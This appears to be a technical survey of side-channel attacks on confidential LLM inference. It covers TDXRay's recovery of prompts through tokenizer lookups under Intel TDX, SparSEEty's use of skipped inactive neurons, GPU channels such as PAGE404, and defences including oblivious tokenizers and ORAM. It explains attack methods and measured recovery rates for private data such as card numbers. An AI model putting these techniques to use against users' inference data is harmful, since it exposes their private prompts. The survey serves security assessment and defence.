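### The four signals behind TDXRay

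Hornetz and colleagues found four signals on three Intel server processors: the Xeon Silver 4510, the Xeon Gold 6526Y and the Xeon 6736P.

SEPTrace tracks page faults to find the order in which the virtual machine uses its pages. It misuses Intel's commands for blocking and unblocking pages, which exist so that the host can move a virtual machine's memory when necessary. After each fault, the host unblocks only the page that caused it, then blocks that page again at the next fault.

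Load+Probe shows whether the virtual machine has read a particular cache line, written to it or left it alone. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, and part of the memory address selects the key. A host that reads protected memory with the wrong key gets only zeros, but the read takes longer if the virtual machine has used the line. The processor can't hold one line under two keys, so it first has to remove the virtual machine's copy. The read took about 350 clock cycles if the virtual machine hadn't used the line. On the Xeon 6736P, it took over 150 cycles longer if the virtual machine had read the line, and longer still if it had written to it. In Flush+Reload, by contrast, a slow read means that the virtual machine hasn't used the line.

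The host can also use performance counters instead of a clock. TDX hides the virtual machine's counts, but the host can still count the events its own read causes. On the Xeon Gold 6526Y, 64 of 411 event types changed with the virtual machine's activity when the host ran on the same physical core, and 26 did when it ran on a different core.

TSX-Probe detects whether the virtual machine has used a cache line, without needing a clock or performance counters. It relies on an Intel feature that groups memory accesses and cancels the whole group if another program interferes. If the virtual machine has a line in the core's first-level cache, the host's attempt to read that line within such a group fails. The host has to run on the same core, but it already does so when it handles a page fault, so turning off simultaneous multithreading doesn't prevent the attack.

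MWAIT-Probe shows when the virtual machine uses a line of protected memory chosen by the host. The host runs an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something accesses that line.

| Signal | What the host learns | Finest detail | Where the host must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Which page the virtual machine uses next | One 4 KiB page | Any core |
| Load+Probe | Whether it has read, written or not used a line | One 64-byte cache line | Any core |
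| TSX-Probe | Whether a line is in the first-level processor cache | One 64-byte cache line | The same core |
| MWAIT-Probe | When it uses a line | One 64-byte cache line | Any core |

Hornetz and colleagues compared the three signals that show single cache lines by using each to try to learn part of the key's first byte from an old table-based version of AES. TSX-Probe succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, taking 89 milliseconds for each. Load+Probe with a clock succeeded in 99.4% of attempts but needed 20 times as many encryptions. MWAIT-Probe succeeded in 97.7% of attempts.

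By default, TDXRay combines SEPTrace to find the page with TSX-Probe to find the cache line.

### Why a tokenizer lookup reveals the text

In llama.cpp, the tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a hash map. A hash function turns the piece into the number of a bucket, which is a short list of vocabulary entries. The program then compares the piece with each entry in turn until it finds a match. Each entry is stored at its own memory address, so the addresses the program reads reveal which piece of text it looked up.

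In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the piece "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813. The first entry in that bucket is "PAINT", which doesn't match, and the second is "Hello". The entries are on different pages, so the host sees a fault for each. The program then uses a different page, which it needs after every lookup, so the host can tell that the search is over.

The last entry the program visits should be the token, but the cache lines it touches there can also contain part of a neighbouring entry. In the example, the neighbour is "fection", from bucket 1,712. The attacker can rule it out because the hash function is public and the program has just visited "PAINT", which is in bucket 2,813. If the first entry matches, the attacker has no earlier entry to compare and picks the candidate nearest the start of the page. Hornetz and colleagues found that this is usually correct.

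The tokenizer also looks up many pieces that aren't in the vocabulary. A search for a missing piece ends at the last entry in its bucket, so the attacker records a false token. But llama.cpp later looks up the tokens it has chosen, in the order of the text, so with Gemma 3 each line of the prompt appears as a readable passage among the fragments. The embedding table, by contrast, reveals a prompt's tokens only in scrambled order.

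Hugging Face's tokenizer library has the same weakness, although it works differently. *OTRO* explains that the library splits a word into characters and then merges neighbouring pieces in rounds, using a table of permitted pairs. For a word that begins with "BPE", the tokenizer first looks up three pairs: the word-start marker with B, B with P, and P with E. If the next round treats the marker and B as a single piece, the observer knows the tokenizer has merged them. Because the merging rules are fixed, an attacker who sees the addresses can replay every step. This explanation is based on an analysis of the algorithm, and the recovery rates below were measured on llama.cpp.

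Tokenization runs on the CPU before the model starts, so encrypting the GPU's memory doesn't hide it. Hornetz and colleagues also ran the model on the CPU, so they didn't test a system with a protected GPU. But a GPU wouldn't change these lookups, because it receives only the finished tokens.

### Finding the vocabulary in memory

Before an attacker can read users' prompts, they must find which physical pages hold the vocabulary. The entries have the same positions within their pages whenever llama.cpp loads the same vocabulary, so the attacker only needs to identify one token per page. For Llama 3.2, that means identifying 2,175 tokens instead of 128,256.

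The attacker sends prompts with known tokens to the model and observes which memory pages it uses. This took about 10 seconds per page, or six hours in total. The attacker has to repeat it after a restart, but frequent restarts would give limited protection. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that a better method could reduce the number of prompts from about 4,000 to 120.

The attacker must know the model's vocabulary but doesn't need its weights. Companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so the vocabulary is often public even when the fine-tuned model is secret.

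### How much TDXRay recovered

Hornetz and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on the Xeon 6736P. Model size should matter little, because the tokenizer does the same work for a larger model with the same vocabulary.

In one test, the victim processed 500 single-sentence questions from a public collection, once each. A language model, GPT-5 nano, then picked the question out of the recovered fragments. In another test, the prompts contained 500 invented customer profiles. The researchers counted a detail as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the raw output. In both tests, the attacker had already located the vocabulary.

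| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average character similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under observation | 62.1 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

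The imperfect reconstructions were still mostly readable. Their average similarity works out at about 80% for Llama 3.2 and 84% for Gemma 3. GPT-5 nano may have repaired some of the public questions using text memorized in training, but that can't explain the results for the customer profiles, because they were new and no language model cleaned them up.

Exact matching also slightly understates the attack's success. With Llama 3.2, the attack often recovered the full stop in an abbreviated address as a slash, turning "Rosewood Ave." into "Rosewood Ave/". The researchers counted this as a failure, although an identity thief could still use the address.

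The virtual machine had one core and processed one prompt at a time. Recovery rates could be lower on a server that tokenizes several users' prompts at once, because the lookups for different prompts would mix.

Hornetz and colleagues informed Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI of their findings in November 2025. They didn't attack any of these companies' services, so these notifications aren't evidence that a particular service leaks. Intel responded in April 2026 that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack. The researchers published the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

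### Whether TDXRay can also recover answers

The measured results for TDXRay cover only prompts. A table in *SparSEEty* lists TDXRay as recovering answers too, but Hornetz and colleagues say only that they expect this to work and haven't tested it.

The expectation is plausible. Each entry in llama.cpp's detokenizer table takes up 40 bytes, and a cache line holds 64. At most one complete entry fits into a line, and an entry that crosses into the next line touches both. Under ideal conditions, the lines used would therefore identify the token exactly. Weiss and colleagues recovered answers from the same component on ordinary computers with a much coarser signal, so a host that can observe single cache lines should be able to do at least as well.

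### Why skipped neurons reveal the text

SparSEEty doesn't involve the tokenizer. It exploits serving software that saves time by not reading weights that can't affect the result.

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which passes every token through thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a number, which the software multiplies by that neuron's outgoing weights. It then adds up the results:

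output = a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + … + aₙ × dₙ

Here a₁ is the first neuron's value and d₁ is the list of its outgoing weights. If a₁ is zero, the product is zero whatever the weights, so the software doesn't need to read them. Activation sparsity means only some neurons are active (non-zero) for any given token. In the tested models that use ReLU or a close variant, neurons were active for an average of 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model.

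The active neurons depend on the token, so the memory pages that the software reads do too. In Llama-2-7b, a neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights of two bytes each, or 8 KiB. That is the size of two pages, so a page fault can show that a particular neuron was active. The *Relocate-Vote* attack on AMD processors also exploited zeros from ReLU, but it needed to read encrypted memory, which TDX prevents.

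To find the memory pages that hold a neuron's weights, the host notes when the virtual machine requests the part of the model file that contains them, then uses page faults to see where the data ends up in private memory. The attacker therefore doesn't have to send the model any prompts. Disk encryption alone doesn't stop this, because the encrypted blocks stay in the same order.

The host can also recover the order of the prompt's tokens, because the software reads the outgoing weights for one token at a time, even during prefill. The host can tell where each token begins and ends by monitoring the code that runs between tokens. The Yonsei researchers showed that this works even when 16 virtual processors share the calculation.

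### From yes/no observations to a token

The host gets one yes/no observation per token from each neuron it monitors. To limit the slowdown, the researchers monitored no more than 100 neurons in most tests, all in the first layer, where activity depends most directly on the current token. They chose the neurons whose combined pattern best distinguished the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text.

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to interpret the pattern. They run this copy on the text recovered so far to rank every possible next token by probability. The attacker then works down the list from the most likely token, calculating which monitored neurons each one would activate. They add the first token that matches the observed pattern to the recovered text and repeat the process for the next position.

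Suppose the attacker monitors five neurons, has recovered "The doctor prescribed" and observes the pattern 10110, where 1 means active. The values here are invented:

| Rank | Candidate | Predicted pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 00110 | No match |
| 2 | antibiotics | 10110 | Match |
| 3 | rest | 11010 | Not tested |
| 9,412 | bicycle | 10110 | Not tested |

The word "bicycle" would produce the same pattern, but it is so unlikely after this text that the attacker finds "antibiotics" first.

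Fifteen yes/no observations have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, just enough to distinguish the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary. In practice, an attacker without the ranking would need more neurons, because a neuron gives a full bit only if it is active half the time. One active for 2% of tokens gives about 0.14 bits. This helps explain why near-perfect reconstruction required at least 80 neurons for OPT-6.7b, whose neurons were active least often, while 30 were enough for the other models.

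When the attack monitors too few neurons, its mistakes can be hard to spot because the method favours plausible words. With 40 neurons, the attack on OPT-6.7b reconstructed the date "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". With 30 neurons, the attack on another model produced "September" instead of "November". In both cases, the text after the mistake was correct.

### Accuracy and slowdown of SparSEEty

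The researchers measured accuracy with BLEU, which reflects how many short sequences of tokens in the reconstruction also appear in the original. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. With 100 neurons, SparSEEty scored above 0.95 on all five models and all five collections of text, which included medical questions, legal cases and airline reviews. These scores cover both prompts and answers.

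Monitoring up to 100 neurons slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%, depending on the model. A customer could easily mistake this for normal variation on a cloud server. Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would slow inference by 33% to 114%, which would be much more obvious.

If the model has a private adapter, the attacker has to monitor more neurons. The attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five models with 200 neurons, and 0.91 on OPT-6.7b with 400. These figures are for small adapters trained to write personalised news headlines, and an adapter that changes the model more might protect the text better. The researchers didn't measure the slowdown from monitoring 200 or 400 neurons.

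The experiments attacked PowerInfer, a program based on llama.cpp that can skip the weights of inactive neurons. Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, produce few activations that are exactly zero, so PowerInfer would normally skip little. The researchers modified PowerInfer to treat the weakest half of each layer's activations as zero. Their results for these two models apply only to servers that do something similar.

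PowerInfer can also split a model between a GPU and the CPU. For this setup, the researchers assumed that the GPU held the more active half of the neurons and the host could observe only the other half. Three models still reached a perfect score with 50 neurons. Nemotron-3-8B reached 0.90 with 400, but OPT-6.7b reached only 0.03 because the neurons that best distinguished its tokens were on the GPU.

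### What each attack requires

| | TDXRay | SparSEEty |
|---|---|---|
| What leaks | Entries the tokenizer looks up | Which neurons are active |
| Text recovered in tests | Prompts | Prompts and answers |
| Resolution | One 64-byte cache line | One 4 KiB page |
| Knowledge of the model | Vocabulary | Weights of the base model |
| Query access | Needed to locate the vocabulary after each restart | Not needed |
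| Software tested | llama.cpp | PowerInfer |
| Other software at risk | Tokenizers with ordinary lookup tables | Servers that skip inactive neurons' weights on the CPU |

The accuracy scores don't show which attack is better, because character similarity and BLEU measure different things and the researchers tested the attacks on different models and prompts.

Both attacks recover text, not parameters. SparSEEty can't reveal the base model's weights because the attacker has to know them beforehand, and the tokenizer that TDXRay observes doesn't use the weights. The experiments therefore don't show whether TDX keeps a company's weights secret.

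Keeping the base weights private stops SparSEEty in its published form. According to *SparSEEty*, an attacker who can query the model could record the neuron patterns of known text and use those instead of the weights, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Deployments that the attacks don't reach

| Deployment on TDX | TDXRay | SparSEEty |
|---|---|---|
| Dense inference on the CPU | Applies | Does not apply |
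| Whole model on a protected GPU | Applies | Does not apply |
| Inactive neurons skipped on the CPU | Applies | Applies |
| Private base weights, public vocabulary | Applies | Does not apply as published |
| Private base weights and private vocabulary | Does not apply as published | Does not apply as published |
| Data-oblivious tokenizer, whose memory accesses don't depend on the text | Does not apply | Applies if the server skips inactive neurons |

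In dense inference, the server reads all the weights for every token, so the pages it reads don't reveal which neurons are active. An assessor can rule out SparSEEty by confirming that the server uses dense inference. Choosing a model without ReLU isn't enough, because the server may still set small activations to zero to save time.

A host could probably use page faults to see which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects on a CPU-based server, because each expert's weights fill far more than one page. The Yonsei researchers didn't test such a model, so this needs a separate check. If a layer chooses 8 of 128 experts, there are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. Real text would use far fewer, but the choice could still reveal a lot about each token.

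Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) limit their findings to Intel TDX on their project website, because their four signals depend on Intel features. Neither group tested AMD SEV-SNP, but it may not stop either attack, because it also leaves page faults, processor cache use and disk requests visible.

Another customer on the same server can't carry out either attack, because blocking the virtual machine's pages requires control of the host.

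## Leakage from GPUs, with and without confidential computing

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and keeps its data in its own memory, so most of the CPU signals described so far don't reveal what it is doing. For example, it has its own page tables, so page faults on the CPU don't show which weights the GPU reads. But programs that run on the same GPU share its caches and memory connections, and the GPU has its own performance counters. An attacker who shares a GPU with a victim can exploit these much as they would on a CPU.

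Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets cloud providers divide some GPUs into partitions for different customers. Each partition has some hardware of its own, but the partitions still share other parts of the GPU.

### Early attacks and Nvidia's restrictions

Two early attacks inferred the structure of neural networks that other programs were running on the same GPU. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) used the GPU's performance counters, and *Leaky DNN* (2020) used context switches, in which the GPU pauses one program to run another.

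Nvidia responded to *Rendered Insecure* by restricting the counters to administrators by default. According to Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* support page, this applies to drivers from version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. An administrator can restore access for ordinary users. An assessor on Linux should check two settings, because driver R610 added a new permission system alongside the old one. If the old setting opens the counters to everyone, the new permissions have no effect.

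This restriction stops only attacks that read performance counters. Two attacks from 2026 don't need the counters, because the attacker observes delays when their own program uses memory.

### PAGE404: leakage through page migration

Nvidia's GH200 joins a CPU and a GPU with a fast connection, so the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. The system moves data that the GPU uses often from CPU memory into the GPU's own memory. It selects this data using 256 hardware access counters, which are separate from the performance counters. Each counter tracks the GPU's accesses to a 2 MB range of CPU memory. By default, when a counter reaches 256 accesses, the GPU interrupts the CPU, and Nvidia's driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU used last.

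*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that MIG partitions share both the access counters and the driver. The attacker, an ordinary user with their own container and partition on the victim's GPU, can use two signals.

The first is the loss of an access counter. The counters form eight sets of 32, and when a set is full, a new memory range takes over another range's counter. The attacker accesses a page almost enough times to make it move, waits, then makes the last few accesses. If the page stays where it is, someone else's memory range has taken over its counter. This resembles Prime+Probe, with counters in place of cache lines.

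The second signal is the time the driver takes to move a page. The attacker triggers a move and counts how many more accesses it can make before the move finishes, normally 20 to 30. The number rises if the victim is keeping the driver busy, for instance by starting a GPU program or allocating memory.

The researchers trained classifiers on both signals:

| What the attacker identified | Signal | Accuracy | Guessing |
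|---|---|---|---|
| One of 25 GPU programs | Delay | 94% | 4% |
| One of 25 CPU benchmark programs | Delay | 89% | 4% |
| One of 20 language models | Delay | 94% | 5% |
| The same 20 models on another provider's machine | Delay | 72% | 5% |
| One of 10 GPU programs | Lost counters | About 95% | 10% |

The CPU result means that a customer who never uses the GPU can still be exposed. The result for lost counters is narrower, because the researchers had changed the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would reveal little through this signal.

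The language-model results show that the attack can recognise a known model, but not that it can work out an undisclosed design. The test on another provider's machine also relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A production server may load its model once and run for weeks, so the attacker would have to be watching during that load.

PAGE404 also estimated the combined number of tokens in a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used one small model, Gemma 3 1B, and 20 prompts, with one request at a time. The attack measures the time until the model finishes and releases its resources, which produces a recognizable pattern. A server that stays ready for the next request may not produce this pattern, and simultaneous requests would make the timing harder to interpret.

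Neither signal revealed any text or weights. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose a more precise attack in which the attacker owns a page in the same 2 MB range as the victim's data. The page and the data would then share one access counter, so the attacker could estimate the victim's number of accesses to within 5%.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It says the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require a shared connection, because the contention is in the access counters and the driver. The published results are coarse, as Nvidia says, but they still matter to customers who want to hide which model they run, and they show that a MIG partition doesn't fully isolate its user.

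### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared access counters, but the GPUs in a server may still use the same main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this shared memory to spy on a language model from another GPU. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data in main memory and times the reads with the GPU's clock. The reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to memory through the same memory controller.

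The delay depends mainly on how many different pages the victim writes to. At 4 GB per second, writes to a small region barely affected the attacker's reads, while writes to a large one slowed them by about 80 nanoseconds. The likely cause is the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the memory addresses a GPU uses. It stores recent translations but has to look up others in main memory, and those lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

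The attack can reveal the length of an answer, but only if the victim uses CPU offloading, in which a model too large for the GPU keeps part of its data in main memory. The attacker measures how long the delays last and converts that time into a number of tokens. When the researchers fixed the answer lengths in advance, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When they let the model end its answers on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

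The attack must first find where each request begins and ends. In tests on the three larger models, it managed this for only six of nine newly started servers. It also merged requests that were a second or less apart.

Answer length can also show that a model refused a request, if its refusals are much shorter than its normal answers:

| Model | How well the attacker detected refusals |
|---|---|
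| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% on two servers, failed on a third |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unreliable |
| Mistral-7B | Not at all |

Each percentage is the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on normal answers, so guessing would score 50%. The attack failed on Mistral because that model answered the forbidden requests at full length. Where the attack works, it reveals that someone sent a prompt the model refused for violating its rules, but it doesn't reveal the prompt's text.

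Song and colleagues recovered no wording, weights or architecture. For most models, their attack sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the GPU was. It extracted no information from a server running vLLM, a widely used serving program, with LMCache, which keeps a prefix cache outside the GPU. That server wrote to main memory in short bursts instead of continuously.

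An assessor can therefore begin by checking whether the model writes steadily to main memory while it generates text. If it doesn't, this attack probably won't work. The attacker and victim must also share a memory controller. In a server with two controllers, the victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't.

### How GPU confidential computing works

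Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. It depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, protected by a technology such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU, and the virtual machine and GPU agree on encryption keys.

A weight starts in the virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU can't read. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weight and copies it to a staging buffer in memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted weight, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.

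On the H100, model weights stay unencrypted in a protected region of the GPU's memory. A firewall blocks the host from reading the region and from using most of the GPU's control registers. The GPU's computing units can't write outside the region, and the circuits that copy data out of it encrypt the data first. The memory chips are hard to probe because they are in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia's threat model excludes such sophisticated physical attacks.

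*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the NVLink connection between H100s is also unprotected, so data moving between GPUs has to take a secure route through the host. It says the newer B100 encrypts its memory and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026) also describe NVLink encryption on the related B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

Encrypted transfers avoid the weakness behind ciphertext side channels. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) explains that a number used in the encryption changes with every message. Sending the same data twice therefore produces different ciphertexts, so the host can't recognise repeated values in the staging buffer. This doesn't stop attacks on the virtual machine itself, such as TDXRay or, on AMD servers without Ciphertext Hiding, attacks that exploit repeated values.

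### What a host can see on the H100

Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined what confidential mode exposes to a malicious host. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), they ran an H100 with a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP and traced six routes by which data moves between the two.

| Route | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
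| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Management commands and replies | Contents hidden, but queue positions and sequence numbers visible. The host can alter queue positions. |
| Transfers through the control processor | Data for Nvidia's driver | Contents hidden, but the time taken can reveal the size |
| Fault reports | Details of memory errors | Contents hidden, but the host can see that an error occurred |
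| Unified virtual memory | Pages that move automatically between CPU and GPU | Page contents encrypted, but some command queues and completion signals unprotected |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Commands readable but signed, completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Weights, users' data and GPU programs | Unknown |

The row for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, matters most for a model's secrets. Gu and colleagues expect CUDA to encrypt everything it sends, but they couldn't confirm this because it is closed-source. Its transfers may well be secure, but customers have to rely on Nvidia's word.

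The timing leak in the second row is coarse. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because sending the command took most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers recorded 4,394 such transfers over the life of one virtual machine, but they didn't try to infer anything about a model from them.

They also read all 16 MB of the H100's register space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so it is unclear whether any of them reveals anything useful.

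The host may also be able to learn the length of an answer, although nobody has tested this. A typical server copies each new token from the GPU to the CPU, so a host that watches the staging buffer could probably count the decode steps.

The number of layers might leak too. Asad and Grunseid imitated a language model with 36 layers and found that each decode step needed about 181 commands to the GPU, five per layer and one more at the end. A host that could count these commands could estimate the number of layers. Recording the whole step in advance as a single command, a common way to speed up inference, would hide this pattern.

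It isn't certain that the host can count the commands. Asad and Grunseid think they go through the control processor. Gu and colleagues found that this processor's queue positions are readable, but they couldn't trace how CUDA sends its commands. An assessor can test this by running two models with different numbers of layers and checking whether the activity in shared memory differs.

### Which counters work in confidential mode

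Confidential computing on the H100 can be off, on, or in a development mode called CC-DevTools. Nertney says that the GPU's performance counters are disabled when it is fully on, because an attacker could use them as a side channel. The server's remote-management controller, which can normally read such counters, gets only general information about the GPU's health. Nvidia gives the same account of the counters on its developer website.

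The development mode makes the counters available again so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. However, according to Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for its profiling tool, profiling doesn't work in any confidential mode. The two documents may describe different software versions. A server with real users should never run in the development mode, and an assessor can check whether it is on in the GPU's attestation report, without resolving the discrepancy.

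Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on the B200 also disables detailed profiling and CUDA's precise event timing. The GPU's global timer still works, so a program can time its own operations.

These settings don't affect the CPU's performance counters, which need their own protection.

### Results with confidential computing on and off

| Work | Confidential mode | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
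| *Rendered Insecure* and *Leaky DNN* | Off | Structure of the network |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Off | Which known model was running, number of tokens |
| Song and colleagues | Off | Length of answers, sometimes refusals |
| Gu and colleagues | On | Details about transfers, but not their contents |

The first three rows don't show that the same attacks work in confidential mode. PAGE404 needs an attacker on the same GPU, while Nvidia's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* describe a mode that gives each confidential virtual machine a whole GPU. The GPU also can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so page migration has to work differently.

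The timing channel between separate GPUs is harder to rule out. According to its release notes, Nvidia supports several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, so an attacker could be using the GPU next to the victim's. However, Song and colleagues detected no signal when data passed through an ordinary staging buffer, and confidential mode sends its transfers through a similar one. The channel may therefore be weaker in confidential mode, but this needs to be tested. A malicious host has less use for the channel, because the host can watch the victim's staging buffer directly.

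Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers weights from a GPU in confidential mode using only software signals. Gu and colleagues note that researchers previously reconstructed neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic between CPU and GPU, which encryption now makes much harder. The lack of a published attack is only modest evidence of safety, because few outsiders have studied this mode and they can't inspect the software that transfers the weights.

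An attacker may also be able to obtain the weights without breaking into the GPU, because they pass through the confidential virtual machine first. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising that machine also defeats the GPU's protection. For example, the forged attestation reports on AMD's Milan servers could expose the weights before they reach the GPU.

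## Choosing defences and testing them

No current processor closes all of these channels in hardware, so a model's operator has to combine several defences. The most reliable defences change the software so that its branches and memory accesses no longer depend on the secret. They work against anyone who observes those branches and accesses, but not against ciphertext side channels. Where changing the software is impractical, the operator can stop sharing hardware with possible attackers. Adding noise and detecting attacks are weaker defences because a patient or careful attacker can get around them. New processor features could fix some leaks for everyone, but customers have to wait for manufacturers to build them.

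### Activation functions that take one path

A branch-free function computes the possible results and selects the right one with arithmetic. For ReLU, a non-branching comparison instruction sets m to 1 if x is positive and to 0 otherwise, and the program returns m × x.

The exponential function takes more care because ordinary versions return early when the result would be too large or too small. A branch-free version can limit its input to between −87 and 88, then perform the same multiplications and additions for every value. All results in that range are normal 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the function needs no early returns and never produces a slow subnormal result. Limiting the input hardly affects accuracy at the lower end, where the function returns about 10⁻³⁸ instead of a number even closer to zero.

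Spielman and colleagues list tanh, softplus, ELU and SELU among the other activation functions that contain an exponential. Language models also use softmax and GELU. The operator has to check the framework's code as well as the mathematics library, because a safe exponential doesn't help if the function calling it has its own branches.

### One oblivious lookup, step by step

An oblivious lookup hides which table entry a program wants. The simplest kind reads the whole table. Suppose a table contains 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the program secretly needs the third entry. It multiplies each entry by 1 if the position matches and by 0 if it doesn't, then adds the results:

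0 × 12 + 0 × 7 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 5 = 30

The program reads all four entries in the same order whichever one it needs, so the addresses reveal nothing.

The scanning time depends on the size of the table and the number of lookups. With 16 bytes per entry, a 128,000-entry vocabulary takes up about 2 MB, or 32,000 cache lines. At 10 GB per second, one full scan takes about 0.2 milliseconds. However, a tokenizer tries many combinations of characters for each token, and *OTRO* reports about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would therefore need about 3.2 seconds of scanning. The actual time would be longer, because many of those lookups go to the table of permitted pairs, which has 280,147 entries.

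A full scan suits the detokenizer better, which needs only one lookup per token. If every entry has room for Llama 3.1's longest token, 256 bytes, the table takes up 33 MB and a scan takes about 3.3 milliseconds. With 8 KiB rows, each scan of the embedding table would read about 1 GB, so moving that lookup to the GPU is usually better.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids reading the whole table by moving entries around. A tree-based ORAM reads one path through a tree and then assigns the entry to a new random path. For 128,000 entries, a path has about 17 levels. A common design stores four entries at each level, so a path holds about 68. But a malicious host can also observe the code that manages the tree, so this code needs a fixed access pattern too. *Obelix* puts the worst case at the square of the path's size, which here is about 4,600 accesses, still 28 times fewer than a full scan. For tables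 with fewer than about 1,900 entries, a full scan takes fewer accesses.

A square-root ORAM stores the entries in a secret random order, along with dummy entries. The program keeps recently used entries in a short list and scans the whole list at each lookup. If the list contains the entry it needs, the program reads an unused dummy from the table; otherwise, it reads the real entry. An observer therefore never sees the program read the same table position twice between shuffles.

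With 128,000 entries, the list holds √128,000 ≈ 358 of them, so a lookup touches only 359 entries. After 358 lookups, however, the program has to shuffle the whole table, which takes roughly

128,000 × 17² ≈ 37 million steps

Spread over 358 lookups, that adds about 103,000 steps to each, nearly as many as a full scan.

### What oblivious tokenizers cost

Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's complete vocabulary in an oblivious table as a defence against their own TDXRay attack. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, depending on the space reserved for each entry's text. They consider this acceptable because a lookup still takes only microseconds per token, much less time than the model takes. They tested the table by itself on a desktop processor, so their timings leave out the rest of the tokenizer and the overhead of TDX.

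The OTRO researchers tested the complete Llama 3.1 tokenizer and came to a less favourable conclusion:

| Design | Slowdown of the tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times |
| Square-root ORAM, without the time for shuffling | 3.6 times |
| Tokenizer on the GPU | 631.7 times |

Even the tree-based version made users wait about three times as long for the first token, averaged over the tested models and prompt lengths. The square-root version would be much faster if the shuffling didn't delay requests.

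The OTRO system moves the shuffling into the background. A tokenizer's tables don't change while the model runs, so the server can keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles another. OTRO also splits long prompts into pieces so that the GPU can process one piece while the CPU tokenizes the next.

The researchers tested this design in a TDX virtual machine with an H100. With a 2,000-word prompt, three of the four models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as they did with an ordinary tokenizer. With 100,000 words, the wait was 2.4% to 4.1% shorter because the tokenizer's work overlapped with the GPU's. An ordinary server could overlap them too, so this result doesn't show that the protection adds no delay. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processed prompts too quickly for the shuffling to keep up, and its wait remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for long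 prompts.

The shuffled copies need 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, and more during reshuffling. The detokenizer uses a tree-based ORAM, which changed the time per token by less than 1% and needed at most 68 MB.

Oblivious lookups still reveal how many lookups took place. Identifying one of 20,000 prompts takes 14.29 bits of information. In a test on that many prompts, prompt length alone revealed 8.75 bits on average, and the number of lookups revealed another 3.94. Adding dummy lookups reduced the leak from the number of lookups to 0.01 bits, but the length stayed visible. OTRO also doesn't cover attacks that observe branches or time instructions, and one of its comparisons still branches on secret data. An operator who expects single-stepping has to replace that comparison as well.

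Operators should also turn off two tokenizer shortcuts. Llama 3.1's tokenizer accepts a whole word immediately if it is in the vocabulary, and Hugging Face's library stores the results for words it has already split. Both shortcuts make memory accesses depend on the text. The researchers turned off both and confirmed that the tokens stay the same without the whole-word shortcut.

### Reading the weights of inactive neurons

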